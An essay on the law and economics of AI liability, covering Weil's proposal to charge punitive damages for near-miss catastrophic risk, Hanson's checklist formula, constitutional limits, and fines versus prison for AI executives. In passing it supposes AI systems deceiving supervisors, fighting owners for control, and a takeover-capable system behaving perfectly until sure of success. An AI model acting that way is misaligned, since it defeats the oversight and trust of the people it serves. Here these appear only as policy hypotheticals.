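Suppose a model has a 1 in 20 chance of deceiving its supervisors and a separate 1 in 20 chance of giving bad medical advice, and either accident would do $100 million of harm. Precautions against deception have an elasticity of 1 and precautions against bad advice have an elasticity of 0.2, for an average of 0.6. If N is $10 billion, the formula gives punitive damages of about $167 billion for the deception and $33 billion for the bad advice. The developer's expected punitive damages total $10 billion, most of it for the deception, which is more closely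 related to the catastrophe.

If a model can cause only one kind of compensable accident, that accident's elasticity is also the average. The second fraction then equals 1, even if preventing the accident would do almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe. A court using this weighting would need a separate rule to exclude accidents barely connected to the larger risk.

To estimate N, Weil suggests testing the model for particular routes to catastrophe. Evaluators would estimate the chance that the model could follow each route and the chance that it would if it could. If those chances were 10 percent and 1 percent, the chance of catastrophe by that route would be 1 in 1,000. The sum over all tested routes is a lower bound, since there may be untested ones. The jury would use the risk that a reasonable person with the developer's information would have seen when the developer trained or released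 the model.

The law also has to separate the harms that belong in N from those a developer could pay for if they happened. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion, although the paper assumed a limit of $1 trillion. Courts could start with a low limit and raise it for any developer that showed it could buy more cover.

### What the invented company would owe

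Suppose that skipping the precaution gives the invented company a 1 in 10 chance of a $100 million accident, in addition to the 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. N is $10 billion and the expected compensable harm is $10 million. An accident that actually does $100 million of harm does ten times the expected amount, so the formula gives $100 billion. If the company has only a 50 percent chance of being held liable for the accident, the court has to double this:

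$10 billion / (0.1 × 0.5) = $200 billion.

The company then expects to pay $10 billion for skipping the precaution, five times what it saves. The award is a hundredth of the $20 trillion fine needed after a catastrophe, because the smaller accident is a hundred times as likely as the catastrophe.

This calculation treats CT as the harm the company could *expect* to cause. Weil defines it that way, but later says that estimating it only requires working out how much harm the system has actually done. On the second reading, the award is only $10 billion. The company has a 1 in 20 chance of paying it, so it expects to pay $0.5 billion and skips the precaution. The drug trial example has the same problem, because its $2 billion award is large enough only if an accident of that kind was certain to happen and to lead to liability.

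A rarer accident needs a larger award, until the company can't pay it.

| Chance of the accident | Award under the formula | Amount the company can pay | Expected payment | Does the company take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $40 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 10 | $200 billion | $200 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 25 | $500 billion | $500 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
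| 1 in 50 | $1 trillion | $500 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 200 | $4 trillion | $500 billion | $1.25 billion | No |

If the accident has a 1 in 50 chance, the award is $1 trillion and the company can't pay it. The company still takes the precaution, because a 1 in 100 chance of losing $500 billion outweighs the $2 billion it would save by skipping it. If the accident's chance falls below 1 in 125, the company no longer takes the precaution.

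### Why economists usually ignore harm that did not happen

Bhole and Wagner (2009), in *On the consideration of potential harm in the award of punitive damages*, report that the standard view in economic theory is that punitive damages should not be based on potential harm. The usual reason is that the injurer will pay for the larger harm if it happens.

Suppose nine out of ten boiler failures do $1 million of damage and the tenth does $11 million. Ten failures do $20 million of damage, and an owner who pays for each one pays the full $20 million. If a court also charged the owner after each small failure for the large one that might have happened, the owner would pay for the large one twice.

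Now suppose the owner can never pay more than $2 million for any one failure. Ten failures still do $20 million of damage, but the owner pays only $11 million. Adding $1 million to the bill for each of the nine small failures would recover the missing $9 million. This is a simple version of Weil's argument. It is consistent with the received view because it applies only where the larger harm would otherwise go unpaid.

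Bhole and Wagner found an exception of their own. The best multiplier does depend on potential harm if the law multiplies damages by less when the actual harm is greater. A limit on what the owner can pay has a similar effect, since the owner pays for all the damage from a small failure but less than a fifth of the damage from a large one. They also note that several studies have found that juries already consider potential harm.

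### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had proposed something similar in *Foom Liability*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself extremely fast, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson was less worried about this than many people, and wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk was high and do little harm if it was low. Because the scenario requires many specific things to happen, he thought there would probably be many near misses for every catastrophe.

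Under Hanson's formula, the developer pays

D = (M + H) × F^N.

H is the harm to the victims, and the legislature chooses M and F. N has a different meaning from Weil's N. It is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
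- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole other people's property.

If M is $100 million, F is 4 and five conditions contributed to the invented company's accident, the company owes $200 million × 4⁵, or about $205 billion. This is close to Weil's figure only because M and F were chosen to make it so. The company would owe $51 billion if the jury counted four conditions and $819 billion if it counted six.

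Weil told Filan that Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubted that it would, because many of the conditions are matters of degree and a jury would have to decide whether a system was "sorta kinda self-improving". Weil also thought it arbitrary to give all eight conditions the same weight. These criticisms are fair, but a jury could apply Hanson's formula using evidence about the accident, whereas Weil's requires estimating the probability of something that never happened. Filan suggested looking for a simple checklist that approximates Weil's formula. Weil agreed that this would be valuable, but nobody has yet produced one.

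Both proposals leave open who should get the money. If 1,000 people shared the hypothetical company's $200 billion, each would receive $200 million for $100,000 of harm. Hanson later added that most of the money should go to a much broader group than the victims, and Weil suggests putting part of it into an AI safety fund.

Diverting the money from the victims would let the company avoid most of it by settling with them privately. If the victims could keep the whole award and had an even chance of winning, they would want about $100 billion to drop the case, so settling would cost the company about as much as it could expect to lose at trial. If they could keep only their $100 million in compensation, they would gladly settle for $1 billion. A law that sends the rest of the money elsewhere therefore has to let the state continue the case after the victims settle.

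### Limits in American law

American courts could not simply adopt Weil's formula. The common law generally allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil expects that plaintiffs could seldom prove either in cases of AI harm. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is more optimistic about existing law and thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it argued in its defense that it could not reduce a serious risk it knew about. Some near misses might therefore already qualify for punitive damages, particularly if the company's own staff had warned it of the risk.

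The Constitution is a harder obstacle. The Supreme Court has held that a grossly excessive award violates due process, partly because defendants need fair notice of how severely a court might punish them. The table compares awards from three leading cases with the two AI examples.

| Case | Compensation | Punitive damages | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BMW v. Gore* (1996) | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 | Unconstitutional |
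| *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) | $1 million | $145 million | 145 | Unconstitutional |
| *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008) | $507.5 million | $2.5 billion | About 5 | Reduced to a ratio of 1 |
| Weil's drug trial | $10 million | $2 billion | 200 | Hypothetical |
| The invented company | $100 million | $200 billion | 2,000 | Hypothetical |

In *BMW v. Gore*, the company had sold a repainted car as new. The Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and how it compared with the civil penalties for similar conduct. The maximum civil penalty in that case was $2,000.

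*State Farm v. Campbell* concerned an insurer that had refused to settle a claim against its customers, the Campbells. The state court had defended the punitive award partly by arguing that State Farm would be punished in only one in every 50,000 cases. This is the ordinary argument for a multiplier, but the Supreme Court replied that it had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. The Court left room for higher ratios of punitive to compensatory damages when a particularly egregious act causes only a small loss.

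In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker*, which arose from the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the Supreme Court limited punitive damages to the amount of the compensation. The limit rests on federal maritime law, which Congress can change. The decision doesn't bind state courts in ordinary injury cases, although it suggests that several justices would like a lower ratio of punitive damages to compensation there too.

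The reference to *potential* harm seems to help Weil. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court upheld a $10 million award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that the only potential harm that counts is harm to the plaintiff.

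A catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the lawsuit. If the hypothetical catastrophe's $10 trillion of harm fell equally on eight billion people, each would lose $1,250. The potential harm to the 1,000 plaintiffs would then be $1.25 million, far less than the $100 million they actually lost.

If courts limited punitive damages to nine times the compensation, the hypothetical company would pay $1 billion in total after the accident. Its expected payment would be $50 million, far less than the $2 billion it would save by skipping the precaution, so it would skip it. To outweigh that saving, a court would have to award just over $40 billion in total, which the limit would allow only if the accident did more than $4 billion of harm.

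### What a legislature could change

A state legislature could abolish the requirement of malice or recklessness, tell juries to count catastrophes that did not happen, and write a formula into the law. It could also change wrongful death law. Weil told Filan that in almost every state, nobody can sue for what the victim's life was worth to the victim. Taken literally, that rule would make the damages for quick and painless human extinction zero, because no survivors would be left to claim for their own losses.

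A legislature cannot repeal the right to due process, but Weil argues that a statute might remove the constitutional barrier by giving companies the warning that the Supreme Court cares about. A statute would certainly help, especially if it also set a large civil penalty for the same conduct, since judges compare punitive awards with civil penalties. But the Court has objected to disproportionate awards as well as unexpected ones, so an award of 2,000 times the harm might still fail even if the law clearly announced it.

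Turning the award into a public penalty would avoid the rules on punitive damages, but it could bring in the constitutional ban on excessive fines. In *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco* (1989), the Supreme Court held that this ban doesn't apply to punitive damages when the government neither brings the case nor takes a share of the money. If a state put part of the award into an AI safety fund, the ban might apply. The state could argue that the penalty wasn't excessive because it was for creating a risk with an expected harm of $10 billion, although $200 billion would still be twenty times that.

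The political obstacles are considerable too. Weil acknowledges that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that courts have for decades not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's simpler proposal for punitive damages. Weil hopes that if governments seriously consider banning some AI development, making companies pay for the risks they create will look moderate.

Strict liability, a less ambitious part of Weil's plan, has at least been drafted as legislation, in a Future of Life Institute (2026) model bill that would impose it on frontier developers. Congress could also stop the states from acting. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier defended a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulations as a way to prevent a patchwork of state liability rules from holding back innovation and small developers. Weil (2025) opposed the moratorium in *The Case for AI Liability*.

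Even a law that overcame these obstacles would have limited reach. Weil (2024) notes in *The limits of liability* that American courts would struggle to collect from foreign developers with few assets in the United States. Liability would also have little influence on a government that took over its AI companies, because officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones.

### Catastrophes without warning

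A near-miss charge does nothing if near misses are too unlikely. One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that people who fear foom expect an AI system capable of taking over to be clever enough to wait until it is almost certain to succeed. Such a system might behave perfectly until the catastrophe, and no one would have an earlier accident to sue over.

Weil accepts that the scheme fails in this case, but doubts that the case is typical. A dangerous system might have narrow goals and not care whether people catch it afterward. It might also try to take over too early, because it expects further training to change its goals. Weil told Filan that accidents need not happen, as long as developers *expect* that they probably would. If developers expected this strongly enough, they would take precautions and might never pay anything.

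The invented company's numbers make this reply more persuasive than it first sounds. If a court could collect $500 billion, even a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident would be enough to make the company take the precaution. But the accident has to come before the catastrophe, and early enough for the court to finish the case. If a system caused a catastrophe a month after its first small accident, there would be no time for a trial.

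### Preventing the accident but not the catastrophe

A developer might instead prevent the small accidents and leave the large risk alone. Weil's formula partly accounts for this. If the invented company reduced the accident's chance from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 without making a catastrophe less likely, the award would double to $400 billion, so the company's expected payment would stay at $10 billion and it would gain nothing.

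That protection disappears once the award exceeds what the company can pay. If a software patch reduced the accident's chance to 1 in 200, the company's expected payment would be $1.25 billion. It would choose the patch over the $2 billion precaution if the patch cost less than $750 million. The patch would leave the catastrophe as likely as before while reducing the chance of a smaller accident that might have led someone to prevent it.

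As under a very large fine, companies can also skip tests that might incriminate them, and so avoid learning about the danger. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying for AI, because governments depend on the companies themselves to discover the dangers. Weil's formula includes risks that the developer *should* have known about, so ignorance is not a complete defense. But a jury would have difficulty determining what a test would have shown if nobody ran it.

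A large pending award can also make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that expects a ruinous judgment and releases something even riskier in the hope of earning enough to survive. If the hypothetical company were waiting for a court to take its remaining $500 billion, the threat of another fine would not deter it, so a court or regulator would have to supervise its work until the case ended.

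Ramakrishnan prefers fault-based liability to strict liability, partly because, as Shavell showed, it works better when a company can't pay for all the harm. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model with a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, or release it more profitably with a 1 percent chance of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability alone, it would choose the more profitable release. The near-miss charge is designed to fix this problem, since N would be $10 billion for the first release and $50 billion for the second. But it can do so only if a near miss is reasonably likely.

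### Juries and small probabilities

The award depends directly on the jury's estimate of a tiny probability. If experts put the invented company's chance of catastrophe between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the award could range from $2 billion to $2 trillion. The jury would also have to estimate how likely the small accident had been and how likely the company was to escape liability for it.

Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how a model failed. This is true, but as with any price, experts who disagree a hundredfold about the expected harm would disagree just as much about the award, even if they all agreed that the precaution was worth requiring.

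Weil also argues, much as Craswell did, that juries' mistakes matter little if they are right on average. That is true only if the company could pay every possible award. Suppose nine out of ten juries think there was no risk of catastrophe, and the tenth thinks the chance was 1 in 100. Their average estimate, 1 in 1,000, is correct. But the nine juries award nothing, and the tenth awards $2 trillion, of which the company can pay only $500 billion. Its expected payment for skipping the precaution therefore falls from $10 billion to $2.5 billion.

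Juries could also be wrong on average. Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi argued that jurors set punitive damages badly because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. Lempert disputed their case for reform in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*. The bias would be hard to avoid here because the jury would estimate the risk of a catastrophe just after hearing how the same model had deceived people. Weil's advice is not entirely consistent. In the post that gives the formula, Weil says evaluators should not revise the probabilities because of the accident, but in the interview Weil said a jury could learn something from it. A court could reduce the problem by relying on risk estimates that independent evaluators recorded before the model's release.

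### Developers who don't believe in the risk

Filan objected that a penalty based on catastrophic risk might not deter a developer who thinks the risk is imaginary. Weil gave the example of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who doubted that AI threatened human survival. Weil proposed compulsory insurance, because an insurer would have more reason to be cautious. But no insurer could cover a $200 billion award if policies are limited to about $10 billion.

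The threat of a large jury award can deter a developer that doesn't believe in the catastrophe, as long as it believes that the small accident might happen and that a jury would take the catastrophe seriously. Suppose the invented company's chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at zero and the chance of the $100 million accident at 1 in 10. If juries would award $200 billion after that accident, the company still expects to lose $10 billion by skipping the precaution. An executive who also dismisses the small accident, or expects to persuade the jury, will not be deterred.

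Ramakrishnan has become less favorable toward lawsuits as models have improved. In 2024 he wrote that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. By 2026 he thought dangerous capabilities were emerging and that regulation before any accident was urgently needed. He also suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harms, fail to hire independent evaluators, or omit a precaution that a comparable developer uses. Juries could decide these questions without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. For the worst harms, he suggests making the company's officers and directors personally liable, but their wealth would run out long before the company's did.

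## Adding prison: when it is worth its cost and how long the term should be

Once a director's own money runs out, the state can't replace prison with a larger fine on that director. The fines-first rule then permits prison, but it doesn't establish that prison is worth imposing. Polinsky and Shavell concluded only that the state should raise the fine to its limit "before possibly supplementing it" with a prison term.

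A prison term is justified only if the extra deterrence saves society more than the prison terms cost. Only terms that people actually serve add to that cost.

Suppose 1,000 people could each commit an act that does $30,000 of harm. Their gains are spread evenly from zero to $20,000, and each of them owns $50,000. The authorities catch one offender in ten. A year in prison is as bad for an offender as losing $30,000, and it costs the state $50,000. If the fine takes everything an offender owns, the expected fine is $5,000. The 250 people who would gain less than that obey the law, and the other 750 offend.

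Adding a year in prison raises the expected sanction to $8,000, which deters another 150 people. They would have gained $6,500 each on average, so society saves $23,500 per person, or about $3.5 million. But 600 people still offend, and 60 of them go to prison at a cost of $80,000 each, or $4.8 million. The year in prison costs more than it saves, even though the fine has reached its limit and most people are still breaking the law. If the act did $50,000 of harm, the saving would be about $6.5 million, which would justify the cost.

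The general condition uses the symbols from the proof that fines should come first. An offender's wealth is y, the probability of liability is p, the term is x years and the harm is e. A year in prison is as bad for the offender as losing α and costs the state β. If the fine is already y, a slightly longer term is worthwhile when

α(e − py + βpx) h(p(y + αx)) > (α + β)[1 − H(p(y + αx))].

The left side is the benefit of deterring a few more people. The expected sanction is p(y + αx), and h describes how many people would gain almost exactly that amount from offending. When the threat deters one of them, society avoids the harm and the expected cost of imprisoning that person but loses the gain, for a net benefit of e − py + βpx. The right side is the cost of the extra prison time for everyone who still offends, and 1 − H is their share of the population. In the example, with no prison yet,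 the left side is $37,500 and the right side is $60,000.

The balance is very different for the invented AI company because the harm is much larger than the cost of a few prison terms. Suppose five executives decide whether to skip the precaution, and ten years in prison would be as bad for each of them as losing $50 million. The five terms would cost society about $252 million, including prison running costs. Skipping the precaution costs society an expected $8 billion. If inspectors discover half of all omissions and courts then convict all five executives, the threat of prison is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1.6 percent chance of changing the decision. This assumes that fines have failed and that the threat has no side effects, such as managers delaying useful models to protect themselves.

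### When money is likely to fall short

*Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (Shavell 1985) sets out the factors that make money penalties insufficient and prison more useful.

One reason to consider prison is that the offender has few assets. Fines can hardly deter someone who owns a few hundred dollars. The largest AI companies could pay the $20 billion fine for the invented company's omission many times over, so this reason applies mainly to small developers and to employees.

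A low probability of liability has a similar effect, because a penalty imposed less often has to be larger to deter and is more likely to exceed what the offender owns. The probability could be low at an AI company that lets in no outside evaluators and tells few staff about safety decisions. But the invented company has so much money that the fine needed to deter it would exceed what it can pay for this reason only if the chance of discovering the omission fell below 0.4 percent.

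A large private gain can also raise the fine needed for deterrence above what the offender can pay, as when the invented company stands to gain $300 billion by releasing its model before its rivals. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with a manager who has a large bonus and modest savings.

The likelihood of harm matters because a law that punishes only harm will seldom punish acts that are unlikely to cause it. Shavell's example is someone who shoots at another person and misses. The invented company's omission leads to a catastrophe only once in 1,000 times, so waiting for the catastrophe before punishing the company would be a serious weakness in the law.

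Whether prison is worth its cost depends most directly on the size of the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues likewise found in their model that uniform fines are best for minor harms and non-monetary sanctions for serious ones. The possibility of a catastrophe is therefore a strong reason to consider prison at any frontier developer. But it doesn't show that monetary penalties fail, and the factors that would show this apply mostly to small developers, companies in a race and individual managers.

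### Why prison should depend on fault

Under strict liability, a developer is liable for an accident even if it took every reasonable precaution. A fine then transfers money to someone else, but imprisoning the managers costs society a great deal and punishes them for conduct that society did not want to prevent. Shavell therefore argued that prison should be used with fault-based liability, under which people who meet the required standard are not punished.

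*The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (Shavell, 1987) showed that courts with perfect information would never have to imprison anyone, because the threat of prison would deter everyone it could and the courts would not imprison anyone else.

This approach spares some people who did something wrong, because no available prison term would deter them. Suppose the worst available term is as bad for someone as losing 100, and that person would gain 200 from an act that does 1,000 of harm. The threat of prison won't stop them, so imprisoning them afterward adds a cost and prevents nothing. By this reasoning, the term should increase with the offender's gain until the gain is too large for any term to outweigh, and then fall to zero.

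Real courts can't identify the people whom no threat would stop, and any defendant facing prison would claim to be one of them. In another of Shavell's examples, an act does 100 of harm, and the worst available prison term is as bad as losing 50. Some people would gain 40 from the act and others would gain 70. A term as bad as losing 40 is just enough to deter the first group. The second group still commits the act and goes to prison, because the court can't tell the groups apart. Deterring one person saves society 60, the harm of 100 minus the gain of 40. If each prison term also costs society 60, prison is worthwhile only if it deters more people than it punishes. A longer term would deter no one else and would raise the cost of punishing the second group.

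At a frontier AI company, a prison term of any length might fail to deter a founder who expects the next model to make the company too powerful for any court to punish, or an exhausted engineer who isn't thinking about the law. A legislature can't exempt either of them without encouraging everyone else to claim the same exemption.

Courts also sometimes convict people who did nothing wrong, and fear of this can prevent useful acts. Shavell imagines a lost hiker who doesn't dare enter an empty cabin to phone for help. A manager at an AI company might hold back a valuable medical model because it is unclear what counts as "reasonable" testing. Prison is therefore easiest to justify for breaches that involve little judgment, such as falsifying a test result or skipping a test that the law specifically requires.

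### What a manager would have to fear

Suppose a manager at the invented company will receive a $1 million bonus if the model comes out on time, which requires skipping the precaution. If the law punishes the manager only after a catastrophe, the chance of punishment is 1 in 2,000. To outweigh the bonus, the punishment has to be as bad as losing

$1 million / (0.001 × 0.5) = $2 billion.

If the law punishes the omission itself and inspectors discover it half the time, the punishment only has to be as bad as losing $2 million.

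The next table assumes that the manager owns $1 million, which a fine takes first, and finds each year in prison as bad as losing $2 million.

| What the law punishes | Chance of punishing the manager | Loss the manager must fear | Prison term needed on top of the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe | 1 in 2,000 | $2 billion | About 1,000 years |
| The omission, if inspectors discover half of them and courts always convict the manager | 1 in 2 | $2 million | 6 months |
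| The omission, if inspectors discover half and courts convict the manager in one case in five | 1 in 10 | $10 million | 4.5 years |
| The omission, if inspectors discover a tenth and courts convict the manager in one case in five | 1 in 50 | $50 million | 24.5 years |

Prison, like a fine, deters little if it is imposed only after a rare catastrophe. Even a 40-year sentence would have an expected cost to the manager of only about $40,000, or 4 percent of the bonus. And if the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to impose either punishment.

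The lower rows may be more realistic than the second, because discovering an omission doesn't show who was responsible for it. Many corporate crimes require proof that someone acted "knowingly" or "willfully", which Coffee says can be exceedingly hard to establish when a white-collar worker breaks a regulation. In an interview with Columbia Law School, he also complains that long investigations seldom get above "the level of the junior lieutenant or maybe the junior captain". Prosecutors lack the resources to convict senior executives, so they leave much of the investigation to law firms paid by the company.

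One remedy is to make a named executive certify that the company has taken each required precaution, much as American law makes executives certify their company's accounts. If this raised the chance of conviction after discovery from one in five to four in five, and inspectors discovered half of all omissions, the prospect of losing $2.5 million would be enough to deter the manager. The prison term could then fall from 4.5 years to nine months.

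### Fining the company or imprisoning the manager

The proof that fines should come before prison doesn't show whether the state should punish a company's shareholders or a manager, because the shareholders bear the fine and the manager serves the prison term.

Posner argued in 1980 that the state should punish wealthy white-collar offenders only with fines, which cost less than prison and, he thought, deter just as well. Coffee (1980) replied in *Corporate Crime and Punishment* that fines are an inefficient way to deter crimes by organizations and that the law should concentrate on the individual who makes the decision.

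Posner's best argument is that prison is an expensive substitute for money the offender doesn't have, so it isn't needed when the offender can pay. In 1985 he wrote that criminal law is "designed primarily for the nonaffluent", while the threat of lawsuits mostly controls the rich. He added that a criminal fine hurts more than its dollar amount because a conviction carries a stigma.

Economists who share this view argue that fining a company can deter its managers even though they don't pay the fine themselves. A company that expects to pay a large fine has a strong reason to supervise its staff and dismiss anyone who might expose it to one. It also knows much more about what they are doing than a prosecutor does. By this argument, the invented company would not let a manager risk a $20 billion fine for a $1 million bonus.

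Coffee's best argument is that a manager may have more to fear from obeying the law than from breaking it. In his example, a crime has a 40 percent chance of discovery, which is too risky for the company. But a manager who obeys the law has a 50 percent chance of missing a profit target and losing their job. The company's conviction would hurt the manager only indirectly, so the manager breaks the law.

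Coffee thought this was common because headquarters typically set profit targets and left each division to decide how to meet them. He blamed most corporate crime on lower and middle managers. In one case, a chemical company's plant manager apparently let toxic mercury into the Niagara River for fear that the company would close the obsolete plant rather than pay to clean it up. A company can't easily discipline people for things they hide from it. It also has less reason to look for what they hide if the fine is more than it can pay.

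Coffee also objects that company fines hurt workers, creditors and customers, so judges hesitate to impose large ones. In the electrical equipment price-fixing conspiracy of the 1950s, the average fine per company was $16,550. Between 1967 and 1970, the Justice Department recommended the maximum antitrust fine in less than a third of the cases it won, although the maximum was only $50,000. A prison term does less damage to the rest of the company, though it hurts the prisoner's family, which may need public support.

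The two sides are partly arguing about different fines. Posner defended fines on people rich enough to pay them, while Coffee attacked fines on companies. Neither argument rules out a personal fine on the manager. In the earlier example, a personal fine just above $2 million would be enough if the manager had the money and courts always convicted them once inspectors found the omission.

A company can repay a manager's fine, perhaps by disguising the money as a bonus, but it can't serve the manager's prison term. This may be the best reason to imprison a manager who could afford the fine. It is weaker if the authorities can detect and forbid the repayment.

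At a frontier AI company, Posner's argument probably works best for founders and Coffee's for salaried staff. A founder who owns 1 percent of the invented company loses $200 million when it pays a $20 billion fine, and can pay a far larger personal fine than an employee can. An employee with no shares loses nothing directly from the company's fine. But Coffee's account of middle managers may fit AI less well than manufacturing, because senior executives are likely to decide whether to release a major model. His account fits better if a team under deadline pressure gives those executives misleading test results.

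By 1981 Coffee was arguing that prosecutors should pursue the company and the manager together, because much of the evidence is the same and each defendant has a reason to testify against the other. For example, a former general counsel of the conglomerate Gulf and Western pleaded guilty and received probation in return for testifying against the company.

To defend his plan to cut the whole senior team's pay, Coffee (2022) pointed out that convicting a company already punishes its shareholders as a group. Such pay cuts don't require proof of what each manager knew, but prison should, because wrongly imprisoning someone is much worse than wrongly cutting their bonus.

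### Offenders who hide their money

The fines-first rule is harder to apply if the state can't see how much an offender owns. Suppose one offender has $100,000 and another has $20,000, and both claim to have only $20,000. If the court believes them and fines each $20,000, the richer one keeps $80,000.

The threat of prison can make the richer offender pay more. Suppose a year in prison is as bad for either offender as losing $30,000. The court offers each a choice between paying $80,000 and paying $20,000 plus serving slightly more than two years. The richer offender pays the $80,000, because pretending to be poor would be worse. The poorer one can't, so he pays $20,000 and goes to prison. The state collects another $60,000 from the richer offender, but only by imprisoning the poorer one for being unable to pay.

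*The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment When Wealth is Unobservable* (Polinsky, 2006) models offenders who have one of two levels of wealth and can hide it from the state. Hiding makes society worse off if the state would have used only fines had it known everyone's wealth. If the state would have used prison as well, hiding makes no difference, because the sentences it would have chosen anyway are enough to make the rich pay more than the poor.

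D'Antoni and colleagues reject that result, finding that hidden money does make society worse off when there are three or more levels of wealth. If the state threatened rich offenders with a heavier total sanction than poor ones, the rich would pretend to be poor. The state therefore has to punish the poor at least as heavily as the rich, even when punishing them less heavily than the rich would be cheaper. They also describe a 1997 model by Steven Levitt, in which the state can't see how much each offender would gain from the crime or how much each dislikes prison. In that model, adding fines to prison may do little good.

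Hidden money should be less of a problem with a large, publicly traded AI company, because auditors check its accounts. It is more of a problem with executives, who can move money to relatives or offshore accounts, and with small private developers. Courts cannot imprison a company, so the threat of prison has to fall on the officers who hide its money. Posner notes that the criminal law already punishes people who fraudulently conceal assets from a creditor. Officers can avoid prison for concealment by disclosing the accounts, so the threat could make fines much easier to collect without imprisoning many people.

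### How long the term should be

*The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment Revisited* (D'Antoni, Friehe and Tabbach, 2022) finds that once the fine has reached its limit, the best prison term is either zero or the longest the law allows, rather than a moderate term that balances deterrence against cost. This result assumes that the state knows offenders' wealth, and it depends on how offenders' gains are distributed.

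The earlier example with 1,000 potential offenders shows why. The table gives the total loss to society, which is the harm minus the offenders' gains, plus the cost of prison.

| Prison term | Loss if everyone owns $50,000 | Loss if everyone owns $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13.13 million | $7.50 million |
| 1 year | $14.40 million | $7.53 million |
| 2 years | $13.73 million | $5.60 million |
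| 3 years | $11.10 million | $1.73 million |
| 4 years | $6.53 million | 0 |
| 5 years | 0 | 0 |

When everyone has $50,000, a one-year prison term is worse than no prison term, because most people still offend and some of them now go to prison. A five-year term is best because it deters everyone, so nobody serves it. If the law capped prison terms at two years, the state should use fines alone.

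When everyone owns $100,000, even a two-year term is worth adding, because the larger fine has already deterred more people and fewer would serve the term. With a two-year maximum, the state should threaten the richer group with prison but not the poorer one. Becker expected the opposite, that prison would be for people who couldn't pay. D'Antoni and colleagues find that either pattern is possible, but that the first holds in many circumstances.

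The losses are zero only if the threat deters everyone. If 100 of the 1,000 people acted without thinking about punishment, a five-year term would send about ten of them to prison at a total cost of $4 million, and all 100 would still do harm. Adding prison would still be better than fines alone in this example, but it might not be for a less harmful act.

The result also depends on the *hazard rate*, which is the share of people still willing to offend whose gain only just exceeds the expected sanction. If that share rises with the sanction, each additional month deters a larger fraction of the remaining offenders, so extending the term becomes more worthwhile the longer it already is. D'Antoni and colleagues note that the hazard rate rises in most of the distributions economists commonly use. D'Antoni, Friehe and Tabbach reach the same conclusion in *Optimal Imprisonment with General Enforcement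 of Law*, where one inspection can uncover many kinds of offense.

The hazard rate can fall instead if a few people would gain far more than everyone else, and a moderate term may then be best. That could be true of frontier AI, where being first might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to one company and very little to another. There are too few companies to measure the distribution of gains well enough to know.

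Long sentences also deter less than their length suggests. Posner calculates that for someone who discounts the future by 10 percent a year, a ten-year sentence is only 6.1 times as bad as a one-year sentence, and a twenty-year sentence only 8.5 times as bad. The public still has to pay for all twenty years. Lengthening the sentence adds even less deterrence for an executive who fears the disgrace of going to prison much more than the time spent there.

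Shavell shows that a shorter but likelier sentence can be cheaper when offenders see a term four times as long as less than four times as bad. Suppose an offender faces a 40 percent chance of five years in prison, which is an expected two years. If the state raises the term to twenty years, a 10 percent chance would keep the expected time the same, but the state may need a 15 percent chance to deter the offender equally well. The expected time then rises to three years, and the extra year may cost more than the state saves on enforcement.

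Fines give the state another reason not to combine rare detection with long sentences. Suppose an offender faces a 10 percent chance of a five-year term and a $10,000 fine, which is all the offender has. If the state doubles the term and halves the probability, the expected prison time stays the same but the expected fine falls by half. To restore deterrence, the state may have to set the probability at 7 percent instead of 5, which raises the expected prison time from 0.5 years to 0.7.

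Both arguments are reasons to spend more on inspectors and less on long sentences for AI managers. They are consistent with the zero-or-maximum result, because that result assumes that the state can't change the probability of liability and that each additional year is equally bad for the prisoner.

Prison is one of several non-monetary sanctions, which Shavell proposes ranking by how unpleasant they are for the offender per dollar of cost to society. Publishing an executive's name and offense might rank high if they value their reputation, because it costs little. Home confinement with electronic monitoring would also be cheaper than prison and would let the offender do some work. The state should try the cheaper sanctions first, for the same reason that it should try fines before prison. Shavell suggests that a day or two in jail might sometimes come before a fine, if it deterred a wealthy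 person as well as a $10,000 fine and cost less than collecting the money.

### Whether prison deters corporate offenders

Direct evidence is scarce, partly because few corporate offenders have served long terms. Among people whom US federal courts sent to prison in 1981, the average sentence was 4.1 months for antitrust crimes and 33 months for securities fraud, compared with 161 months for bank robbery, according to figures Posner collected. Congress sharply raised the penalties for many white-collar crimes in 2002, but judges were often unwilling to impose the longer sentences.

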